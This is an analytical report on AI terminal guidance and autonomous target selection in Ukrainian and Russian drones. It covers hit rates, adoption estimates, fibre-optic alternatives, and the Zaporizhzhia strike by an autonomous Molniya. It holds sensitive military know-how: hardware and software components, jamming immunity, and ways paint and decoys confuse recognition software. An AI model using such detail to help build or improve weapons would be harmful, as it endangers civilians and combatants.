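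His figures also suggest how much terminal guidance could achieve. The team lost 31 per cent of its sorties to enemy jamming, about 3 per cent to Ukrainian jamming, and at least 3 per cent to interference from other drones. In another 10 per cent or so, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. If software had saved every drone lost to jamming or interference, and warheads had failed at the same rate, the team would have succeeded in about 73 per cent of sorties. Bondar's 70–80 per cent is therefore possible for a team like this one, but only if the software almost never misses and the jamming never starts before the pilot has found the target.

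The website Trench Art argues that Jajcay's account is out of date because AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. It dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on middle-strike drones to 2026. Yet Vivdych's figures show Ukraine's National Guard moving most of its FPV fleet to fibre-optic cable by September 2026. Cables snag on obstacles and make it hard to circle a target, and in 2025 a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. There would be less reason to accept these drawbacks if terminal guidance had solved the jamming problem. Unlike a cable, terminal guidance helps only after the pilot has found the target.

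### TFL-1

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 has more published results than most modules. It is a camera and small computer that replace an FPV drone's front camera and take over for the last 400–500 metres, and it costs $50–100. Velhan lists three modes: manual tracking, AI targeting and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured vehicles. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes an October test in which the pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road, waited for a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the controls. The drone then flew itself to the car.

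The company's claims about TFL-1's effect have varied. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* reported that the module raised mission success two to five times and added 10–20 per cent to the cost. Two months later, Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, which covered the launch of a $448 drone with the module built in, quoted the company's chief executive as saying that the module raised success two to four times and added 10 per cent to the cost.

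Even a much smaller effect would justify the price. If the module adds 10 per cent to the cost of a drone, it lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises by more than a tenth, for example from 43 to 48 per cent. Widespread purchases of TFL-1 are therefore weak evidence that it doubles or quadruples the hit rate.

The first results from soldiers were mixed. Velhan said all of the first ten test launches hit their targets, including some hidden from the radio signal. A pilot in the Nemesis brigade said roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The commander of another brigade, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), praised TFL-1 for helping pilots overcome jamming but gave no hit rate.

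A sales pamphlet for Schmidt's Bumblebee, cited by DroneXL (2026), claims direct hits in more than 70 per cent of attacks. One hit may not destroy a well-protected vehicle. In April 2025, a Russian armoured vehicle covered in anti-drone protection kept moving after one Bumblebee struck it, and a second was needed to destroy it.

| Drones and source | Success rate | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
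| Manual, most pilots (CSIS interviews) | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots (CSIS interviews) | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Manual, one team's records (Jajcay) | 43% | 2.3 |
| Autonomous final approach (CSIS interviews) | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |
| TFL-1, first test launches (Velhan) | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| TFL-1, first combat strikes (Velhan) | About 10 of 20 | 2 |
| Bumblebee, sales pamphlet (DroneXL) | Over 70% | Under 1.4 |

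The higher rates come from interviews, a sales pamphlet and a test, while the two rates from combat units, one with AI and one without, are only seven percentage points apart. The units faced different targets and different jamming, so this comparison doesn't show how large the effect is either. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. The software could still help a lot on average, because many pilots have little training and many links fail, though a good pilot with a clear signal may do better without it.

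Manufacturers are now putting terminal guidance on longer-range drones, where hills and the horizon are more likely to cut the link. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that Ukraine had certified the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with TFL-1 and a range of 40 kilometres.

### Missed targets, decoys and paint

Detectors are less reliable than trackers. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but it still missed many of them. The officer expected this to improve. He spoke anonymously and gave no miss rate, but unlike the manufacturers, he had no product to promote.

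Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, was more optimistic. He said his company's model could identify Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty, and that the next version would match the very best pilots. In his demonstration, each vehicle had a percentage above it, with lower figures for vehicles in the background and up to 90 per cent for some nearer the camera. These percentages are confidence scores, not hit rates or detection rates. A tank that the detector misses gets no score, so a model could show high percentages and still fail in the way the officer described.

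Both armies also use inflatable tanks, fake artillery positions and camouflage to mislead software and people. CSIS claims that AI can pick up subtle differences that expose a decoy, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both can be true, because a model may learn to recognise one kind of inflatable tank and fail on the next, so developers have to keep retraining it on new footage.

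After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that this might confuse target-recognition software by making the aircraft look less like the images it has stored. She did not say how often this worked.

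These tricks matter less when a person picks the target. Paint that confuses a detector won't stop a pilot from marking the aircraft by hand, and a tracker can then follow it. An inflatable tank works only if the pilot mistakes it for a real one, but the software will then steer the drone into it just as accurately.

In NORDA's test, the drone tracked a car for half an hour whatever the driver did, but the car was alone, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way. Tracking a truck that passes behind a building or drives among similar trucks would be much harder.

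### Aiming without choosing

In all these systems, the pilot chooses the target and the software does the aiming. Breaking Defense, citing Bondar, reports that the software can fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres only after a person has selected the target. The Fourth Law's head of testing also told NPR that humans select the target, and Stepanenko describes Russian drones with optical homing in the same way. Under the American definitions, these are semi-autonomous weapons.

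Choosing a target also involves judgements that the software doesn't make. At Borysivka, Lipa and his navigator decided that a Russian drone team was probably in the building. The Bumblebee's software only had to keep the building in view and steer towards it, and would have done the same if civilians had been inside.

A longer lock range leaves more time for such a judgement to become wrong. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds and 2,000 metres in 80 seconds. In 80 seconds, a truck travelling at 10 metres per second can drive 800 metres, perhaps into a village. In both attacks described by The New York Times, NORDA's test pilot broke off just before impact, which he could do only because he had a working link.

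Some drones also use this kind of image recognition to search for targets themselves. Software that provides only terminal guidance cannot start an attack, because a crew has to launch the drone and a pilot has to fly it to within a kilometre or two of a target and mark it. If this software stopped following commands, it could make the drone miss or hit something else nearby, but only in the last seconds of an attack that people had begun.

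## How many drones in Ukraine carry AI guidance

Ukraine publishes figures for the drones it buys, but apparently not for how many can steer themselves onto a target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) that contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice as much as a year earlier. FPV drones made up the largest share, but the ministry did not list those with AI guidance separately. Estimates therefore have to rely on researchers, a few foreign-funded orders and the companies that sell the software.

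In the counts below, a drone has AI guidance if its onboard software can at least follow a target and steer towards it. Software that only flies the route does not qualify.

### The years up to 2024

Ukraine's drone industry was tiny when the full-scale war began. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, puts output in 2022 at about 5,000 drones from seven companies. There seems to be no count of AI-guided drones for 2022 or 2023. The number was probably very small, since reports of working Ukrainian systems first appeared in autumn 2024.

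Even the total number of drones is uncertain for 2023. *Game of drones* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, puts the industry's sales at 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. The 2023 value can't be used to estimate the number of drones, because the category also includes crewed aircraft. Dividing the 2022 value by Molloy's 5,000 drones, for example, gives 2.8 million hryvnias each, far more than an FPV drone costs.

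The first usable share is 0.5 per cent for 2024, based on CSIS's figures of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and nearly 2 million drones built. Breaking Defense, reporting on the same study, wrote that Ukraine had contracted for nearly 2 million drones. OSW gives separate figures for the two, with about 2.2 million drones produced and 1.6 million contracted. Bukvy's *State contracts must get Ukrainian army 1.6 million drones* also puts the number contracted at 1.6 million, with about 367,000 of them still due by the end of the year.

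The 10,000 drones are 0.45 per cent of those produced and 0.63 per cent of those contracted, so it makes little difference which total is used. Ukraine also imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, and adding them to production would lower the share to 0.36 per cent.

The figure of 10,000 is less certain than the total. Bondar told Breaking Defense that it included only the drones that definitely used AI guidance, and that the real number might be much higher. Even if it were five times higher, AI-guided drones would have made up only about 2.5 per cent of the total.

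### Orders and vendors' claims since 2025

Drone supply grew quickly after that. The defence minister said in December 2025 that the forces would receive 3 million FPV drones that year, almost 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (ArmyInform, *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will*, 2025). A deputy minister put output of all drones at 4 million in 2025 and the target for 2026 at 7 million (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*, 2026).

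Molloy gives a higher figure of 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025. OSW had forecast the same number for drones of all types, so Molloy's figure may also cover all types. She also describes the growth from 5,000 to 4.5 million as 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold.

Bondar estimated in early 2025 that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million. The numbers in known orders and vendors' claims are far smaller.

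Auterion, a drone software company, agreed to supply 33,000 "strike kits", each with a small computer, a camera and a radio. Its chief executive said it had previously shipped thousands and was now shipping tens of thousands, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (2025). The company promised delivery by the end of 2025, but there is no public confirmation that all the kits arrived. In July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with terminal guidance, according to Rozouvan's *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (2026), published by the defence publisher Janes. Germany is paying for the drones.

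NORDA Dynamics, which makes the Underdog module, says it has scaled its modules to "tens of thousands of combat applications", according to TechUkraine's *Ukraine's NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025). "Applications" could mean drones or individual uses.

The largest claim comes from The Fourth Law, which merged in December 2026 with Odd Systems, a camera manufacturer. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that their products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones, and that more than 70 Ukrainian units use the autonomy systems. But the drone count includes drones that have only a camera, and it covers the whole period since the companies were founded in 2023. Even if all of them had a guidance module, the total would be less than the million that Bondar thought Ukraine wanted in 2025 alone.

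A defence source confirmed in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy, makes both the Hornet and the Bumblebee.

| Year | Drones with AI guidance | All drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No count; probably almost none | About 5,000 built (Molloy) | Probably near zero |
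| 2023 | No count | No reliable count | Unknown |
| 2024 | 10,000, a minimum (CSIS) | 1.6 million contracted, 2.2 million built (OSW) | 0.5–0.6% |
| 2025 | 33,000 Auterion kits (vendor's promise, Ukrainska Pravda); at least 20,000 from NORDA, some perhaps from 2024 (vendor's claim, TechUkraine) | 4 million built (Kyiv Post) | About 1.3% from these two vendors |
| 2026 | 50,000 Shrikes being delivered (vendor's figure, Rozouvan); over 10,000 Hornets in three months (defence source, Rozouvan); part of The Fourth Law's "hundreds of thousands" (vendor's claim, Militarnyi) | Target of 7 million (Kyiv Post) | 0.8–20%, estimated below |

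The rows do not show a clear trend because the 2024 figure is a researcher's minimum, while the later ones are mostly promises and claims from companies looking for customers or investors.

### What the Hornet figure means

At the reported pace, Ukraine would use 40,000 Hornets a year. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the industry's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. The Hornets would equal 0.5 per cent of that capacity, the same as the share for 2024.

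Dividing the 40,000 Hornets by the 8 million FPV drones does not give the share of drones with AI guidance. The Hornet is only one of the AI-guided models, and it belongs to a different class from FPV drones. The 8 million figure is also the number of drones factories could make, rather than the number they have made.

It makes more sense to compare the Hornet with other middle-strike drones. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukrainian industry makes tens of thousands of these a year. If that means 20,000 to 90,000, not counting Hornets, then Hornets make up 31 to 67 per cent of the total. The Janes source said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance, so at least 15 to 33 per cent of all middle-strike drones would have used it. This estimate rests on one unnamed source and a vague production figure, but AI guidance is probably much more common on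 middle-strike drones than on FPV drones.

### A low and a high estimate for 2026

The low estimate uses the most conservative interpretation of vendors' claims and assumes that Ukraine meets its production target. The high estimate uses a generous interpretation of the claims and assumes that production has not grown since 2025.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Shrikes with Auterion guidance | 25,000 (half arrive by the end of the year) | 50,000 (all arrive) |
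| Hornets | 10,000 (only the three reported months) | 40,000 (the same pace all year) |
| The Fourth Law's modules | 10,000 (200,000 drones in all; a tenth have modules; half of those date from 2026) | 400,000 (500,000 drones in all; every one has a module; four-fifths date from 2026) |
| NORDA's modules | 10,000 (20,000 over two years) | 100,000 (slightly above "tens of thousands", in a single year) |
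| Other makers | None | 200,000 (half as many as The Fourth Law) |
| Total with AI guidance | 55,000 | 790,000 |
| All drones | 7 million | 4 million |
| Share | 0.8% | 20% |

The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out every other maker, including the one behind the widely used VGI-9. The high estimate is probably too high. Contract spending doubled in the first half of 2026, so production has very likely grown, and the same 790,000 would be 11 per cent of 7 million drones. A share between 2 and 10 per cent seems most plausible, but the evidence does not support a more exact estimate.

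The Fourth Law's modules account for more than half of the gap between the two totals. If the company published its guidance module sales separately from its camera sales, that number would improve the estimate more than any other single figure.

Excluding British-supplied drones and long-range drones that navigate by themselves matters less. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026* that Britain will supply at least 120,000 drones in 2026, but that is under 2 per cent of Ukraine's production target. Counting the long-range drones would add about one percentage point. Molloy reports that Ukraine launched 110 of them in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026, or 84,000 a year at the March pace.

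### Drones' share of strikes

Drones of all kinds carry out a far higher share of strikes. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that FPV and bomber drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, each confirmed on video, and that drones destroyed more than 80 per cent of enemy targets. In June 2026 he reported more than 800,000 targets since January, including 181,000 in May, and a drone share above 90 per cent, according to *Fedorov* (Glavnoe, 2026). By September he had left office and was citing 95 per cent, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

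Other figures measure different things. The National Security and Defense Council attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Molloy attributes 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, and about 80 per cent of casualties, to small battlefield drones. Drones clearly cause most of the deaths at the front, but the rise from 80 to 95 per cent may partly reflect changes in what officials counted.

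Combining the two shares gives a rough estimate of how many strikes used AI guidance. If guidance doubles a drone's chance of hitting, guided drones would make 1.6 per cent of the hits if they were 0.8 per cent of all drones, and 33 per cent if they were 20 per cent. With drones carrying out 90 per cent of all strikes, software would have steered the final approach in 1.4 to 30 per cent of all strikes.

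The hit total cannot narrow this range. In 2025 there were about 27 confirmed hits for every 100 FPV drones the forces received. A fleet with guidance on a fifth of its drones would produce that result if guided drones hit 75 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 15 per cent, but so would a fleet with no guidance whose pilots hit 27 per cent of the time. Many of the hits also came from reusable bombers rather than FPV drones. Molloy reports that one of these bombers, the Vampire, was the most effective strike system of 2025 according to data from the government's points scheme.

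### Points for confirmed hits

Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, a drone unit earns 12 points for killing an infantry soldier and 8 for wounding one. It earns 25 points for killing or wounding a drone operator, 40 for destroying a tank and 50 for destroying a rocket artillery system. Fedorov started the scheme in 2023, so he had a personal interest in good results.

Units have to show drone video of a hit, so it is hard to invent one. But they compete for points, and President Zelensky has given awards to the commanders of the best-scoring units. This gives crews a reason to report a wounded soldier as dead or claim a vehicle that was already out of action. Such vehicles are common, since another weapon had already hit most of the targets that Jajcay's FPV team attacked. The points also influence what crews attack. A drone operator is worth 25 points, more than two infantry soldiers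 combined.

Requiring video of each strike probably exaggerates drones' share of strikes. Drone crews routinely film their attacks, while artillery hits are filmed only if a drone happens to be watching, and mines often explode unseen. AI-guided hits may be undercounted because terminal guidance is most useful after the video link has failed, when a second drone has to film the impact.

A confirmed hit also does not necessarily destroy its target. Fedorov listed more than 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in 2025, along with hits on 29,000 heavy weapons, 62,000 lighter vehicles and other targets, and 32,000 drones. These total about 363,000, less than half of the 819,737 hits. The rest may include lighter damage, repeated hits and attacks on empty positions.

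Average monthly hits were 2.3 times as high in early 2026 as in 2025, but the monthly number of soldiers killed or seriously wounded was only 1.7 times as high. A larger share of hits may have been on equipment rather than people, or officials may have been counting more kinds of target.

### Fibre-optic cables instead of AI

AI guidance has not spread further partly because fibre-optic cables also solve the jamming problem. OSW writes that the first fibre-optic drones appeared in Ukraine's forces in 2023, but that Ukraine dropped the idea in favour of AI. Cable was expensive then. A manufacturer told Molloy that a 500-metre spool cost $1,000 in the early days. Russia began using its own fibre-optic drones in combat in 2024. OSW considers their mass use from early 2025 one of the key advantages that helped Russia push Ukrainian forces out of its Kursk region. Ukraine's first deliveries of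 fibre-optic drones followed in April 2025.

Ukraine then caught up quickly. The defence ministry's procurement agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones* (2026). That was about 16 per cent of the 2.4 million FPV drones the agency supplied that year, and several times the number of AI-guided drones the two vendors claimed for 2025. By April 2026 the forces had received about 344,000 more, at roughly three to four times the monthly rate of 2025.

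Later estimates of the share are higher but cover different groups. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put it at 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones in April 2026, without giving a source. The 70 per cent that Vivdych reported in September covers only the National Guard.

The more FPV drones use cable, the fewer are likely to need AI guidance. If 70 per cent of all drones used cable and none of those had a guidance module, two-thirds of the rest would have to carry one for the high estimate of 20 per cent to be right. With StrategyPage's figure of 32 per cent on cable, only 29 per cent of the rest would have to carry one.

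Unlike terminal guidance, a cable also gives the pilot a clear picture for the whole flight. The pilot can search for a target inside a building or a basement, or land the drone beside a road and wait for a vehicle. Cable-guided drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and Molloy mentions reports of 40 to 50 kilometres since then. Middle-strike drones fly too far for any of these cables, which helps explain why AI guidance has spread so quickly among them.

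Cable-guided drones depend on China, which supplies about 90 per cent of the fibre on the market. In early 2026 fibre prices rose and fluctuated by two to six times, so the ministry began adjusting its contracts. If fibre stays expensive, AI guidance will become more attractive for short-range drones too.

### Cost, components and reliability

The cost of AI guidance varies widely. Auterion's contract for 33,000 kits was worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit, which is more than many FPV drones cost. Equipping all 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine received in 2025 would have cost about $4.5 billion with these kits, or $150 million to $300 million with TFL-1 modules, which cost $50 to $100 each. Price alone therefore doesn't explain why so few drones have even the cheap modules.

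Manufacturers also cannot meet demand for AI guidance. The Fourth Law and Odd Systems said they merged mainly because demand for their cameras and autonomy systems exceeds what they can produce. Their communications director told Militarnyi that dependence on Chinese components was "critical". The companies plan to make their own thermal imaging sensors in Europe and the United States, but the first products are due only in 2027.

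Reliability held back adoption too, at least until 2026. In October 2025, OSW judged that AI guidance needed more development before Ukraine could deploy it widely. One of the main obstacles was poor video from the onboard cameras, which made targets hard to identify and track. A month earlier, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that AI drones still couldn't hit moving trucks. Yet several makers had already claimed or demonstrated that their modules could cope with moving vehicles. Software that worked in tests was probably still failing too often in combat.

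This had changed by 2026 for at least one class of drone. Axe describes AI-guided middle-strike drones relentlessly attacking Russian supply convoys from that spring onward.

### Russian numbers

Few figures exist for Russia, and most come from its enemies or from weak sources. StrategyPage estimates that Ukraine uses 30 per cent more drones than Russia, and that 24 per cent of Russian drones are fibre-optic. Molloy estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Together, these estimates imply that Russia used about 150,000 a month, roughly 37,000 of them fibre-optic.

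There is no comparable figure for AI guidance. NPR reported in October 2026 that Russia was also deploying AI-enabled drones, and Ukrainian specialists have taken apart several models, but they cannot tell from wreckage how many Russia has built. Investigators are also more likely to examine and publicise an unusual drone than an ordinary one, so AI-guided drones would make up a larger share of published finds than of the Russian fleet.

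## Drones that select their own targets

A drone is an autonomous weapon if it attacks the first truck its software finds instead of one that a pilot has marked. Such attacks are hard to prove because an explosion looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target. Investigators have to infer which one did from the wreckage and from how the drone flew, and most of them work for one side in the war.

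### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, Kramer reported in The New York Times that the drone had no human pilot (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

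Russian operators had programmed the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, to fly to this petrol station. According to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts Kramer interviewed, its software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider, a Russian investigative site, reports that it failed to get round a building near the station.

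The drones attacking the city had no antennas, so nobody could have steered them by radio, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders suspected that they were flying themselves. They carried a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Radio silence alone does not prove that a drone is autonomous, because Russia is also testing a Molniya that an operator steers through a fibre-optic cable.

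The contents of the computer are better evidence. Russia had not encrypted them, and Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images, as well as code showing which types of object the drone would recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The drone could have used the images to find the station without satellites or a pilot. Only the code helps establish whether the drone or a person chose the target, and it is known only from the officials' account.

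Officials showed reporters only the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The same computer could also be used just for navigation by image matching. Ukrainian officials have a reason to publicise the case because it draws attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. But their account of how the weapon worked is probably right, since they had found the same combination of parts before 6 July and it closely resembles the equipment of an older Russian drone, the V2U.

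Whether the drone was "fully autonomous" is less clear. People chose the petrol station, the time of the attack and the types of object the software would look for, so the software chose at most which object at the station to hit. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, and the tanks and pumps at one petrol station could be such a group. But the drone was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it detected near the end of its route, even at the wrong station. It hit a wall first, so the attack did not show whether it would have done this.

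Because the drone had no link to an operator, nobody could steer it away from the wall or the people nearby. The choice of propane tanks did not directly cause the deaths, since a drone flying to preset coordinates could have hit the same wall.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of civilians being killed by a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) greatly broadened this claim, reporting that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That would include soldiers, whose deaths in such attacks would be harder to trace. CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in April 2026, although they may have been wounded rather than killed.

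Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had also aimed these drones at petrol pumps and military recruitment centres. The reasons remain unclear, but Russia may have chosen such targets because they are easy. A propane tank stands still in the open and looks much like other propane tanks, so it is a simpler test than a truck parked under trees.

### The Molniya without an operator

CSIS reports that every mass-produced Molniya has some machine vision, but an operator normally picks the target. The drone's computer then follows the target without identifying it. The AI version removes the operator and adds software that recognises types of object.

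Ukraine says that Russia began testing this version in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Interceptor drones first shot some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 1 July, BlackSeaNews reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had hit a target in Ukraine. Two days later, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described their use as widespread. Ukrainian defence technology adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said on 7 July that Russia was using AI on ordinary Molniyas "on all fronts". But Kramer's sources still called the system experimental in August, so early reports of mass use may have referred to several waves of drones over one city.

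Removing the antenna makes the drone immune to jamming and leaves no radio signals for detectors to pick up. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* adds that the AI Molniya has a small radar signature and gives off little heat, so defenders may not notice it until it is almost above its target, and they then have to shoot it down. One recovered drone had a circuit that would set off an explosion if someone opened the top cover. According to preliminary Ukrainian assessments, Russia's 50th Varyag brigade is the main user, alongside Rubicon, a unit that often tries out new drones.

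### The V2U and the May 2025 attack

Beskrestnov thinks the AI Molniya grew out of the V2U. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he says Russia spent several years trying to train a neural network for the V2U, apparently succeeded, and is now moving the technology to the Molniya, a much more common drone. He says the AI Molniyas usually run YOLOv5, an open-source object detector. CSIS reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5 too, also on a Jetson Orin. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms.

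CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". It cites a May 2025 attack in which seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as software choosing a target and the drones reacting as a group to what they found.

The timing of the evidence weakens this interpretation. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained modems for the mobile phone network. The seven drones in May may have had them too, in which case an operator could have seen the vehicles and redirected the attack. Only the drones recovered in October and November lacked modems. CSIS's best evidence that nobody could intervene therefore dates from about five months after its best evidence that the drones changed targets.

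The drones found in autumn are stronger evidence that the V2U selects its own targets. They had no modem, so a V2U of this kind that attacks anything other than a preset place must be using its own software to find it. Other Russian drones that developers promote as autonomous do less on their own. According to ISW, operators choose the target for the Tyuvik, and the drone handles only the final attack.

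V2Us may also coordinate without radio. CSIS describes groups of six or seven flying at staggered heights, with different markings painted on their wings. If air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and then regroup. CSIS infers from images and observed behaviour that the drones' cameras may recognise the markings. If so, a group could share simple information, such as that one member has disappeared, as long as the drones can see each other.

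The evidence that larger Russian drones select their own targets is weaker. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says the Geran-4 detects and strikes targets on its own. But in July 2026 Beskrestnov still described full automation of the Shahed family, which includes the Gerans, as a future development. The Geran-4's confirmed use of image matching is for navigation, which some reports may have mistaken for target selection.

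### What the Hornet decides

Ukraine's Hornet, a middle-strike drone, is harder to classify than the V2U and far more common. In many videos from Ukrainian brigades, the drone flies along a road, a red square appears around a truck, and the drone dives. The square suggests that software has recognised the truck, but a viewer cannot tell whether a person then approved the attack.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's general description of how AI works on middle-strike drones. By the ministry's account, an operator first flies the drone to a designated grid square, and onboard software then takes over. The software searches the camera image for military equipment, marks a target once it recognises a valid one, and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry does not say whether a human approves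 the marked target before the dive.

In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says that the Hornet can select its own target once it is in Russian-held territory, even without a connection to its pilot. But he also says that the precise role of AI "remains unclear". The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, would not comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer France 24's questions. Rozouvan describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, but this does not show whether crews use it that way.

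The ministry and Barros agree more than they seem to, since both describe software that finds the truck. They differ mainly in how much a person has decided beforehand. The software has little left to select when a person sends the drone to a grid square where scouts have just seen ten fuel trucks, and much more when the drone is allowed to search a highway for an hour.

The choice of area also affects how many mistakes the software makes. Suppose it marks 80 per cent of the military trucks it passes and wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a supply road with five military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles, it would mark an average of four military trucks and one civilian vehicle, so one mark in five would be wrong. In a town with one military truck and 100 civilian vehicles, about six marks in seven would be wrong. The software's error rates are the same in both places, so the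 person who assigns the area can do more to protect civilians than a modest improvement in the software would.

Unlike the AI Molniya, the Hornet still has a radio link. Russian photographs show antennas in its wings, and a Russian blogger says its control signal is hidden in civilian Wi-Fi traffic. A Ukrainian interviewed in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind the Lines* said Ukraine had installed Starlink satellite terminals on strike drones such as the Hornet.

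The videos also suggest that the link was working. A Hornet normally destroys its camera on impact, so the footage must have reached the crew before then. Someone could have been watching those attacks and perhaps approving the targets. But an attack without a link leaves no such footage, so the published videos cannot show how often the Hornet acts alone. Trench Art's *Ukraine's New AI Drone Buzzes Right* describes the software finishing an attack after the operator loses contact, which it could do whether or not the operator had already accepted the target.

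| What happens after the software marks a truck | Category under the American definitions |
|---|---|
| An operator approves the target, and the drone dives | Semi-autonomous |
| The drone dives unless an operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The link is down, and the drone dives at a truck nobody has selected | Autonomous, without supervision |

The same Hornet could be used in all three ways, depending on its settings, its orders and the strength of the signal.

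Russian soldiers have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse recognition software. A pilot could still mark a striped truck by hand, so the soldiers seem to believe that software does at least some of the searching. They may be wrong, or may be trying anything that could help.

### Ukrainian tests in Crimea

Ukraine has also tested a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told The New York Times after his dismissal that the drone had carried out test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The article does not give the drone's name or the number of strikes. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from the strikes.

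Fedorov has an interest in promoting this technology. He mentioned the weapon as an example of work he might join if he moved to the private sector. But he had little reason to understate Ukraine's progress, which makes it more believable that the weapon was still being tested.

Fedorov's statement must have been about a weapon other than the Hornet, because Ukraine was already using Hornets by the thousand. Either he thought that Hornet crews normally choose or approve the target, or he saw the missing radio connection as the important difference.

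Ukrainian officials use "autonomous" for other drones too. In June, Fedorov said that Ukrainian interceptors were autonomously shooting down Shaheds. According to NV, an operator watches the targets in real time, selects one and orders the attack before the software starts guiding the interceptor. Because a person chooses the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon.

### When the first one appeared

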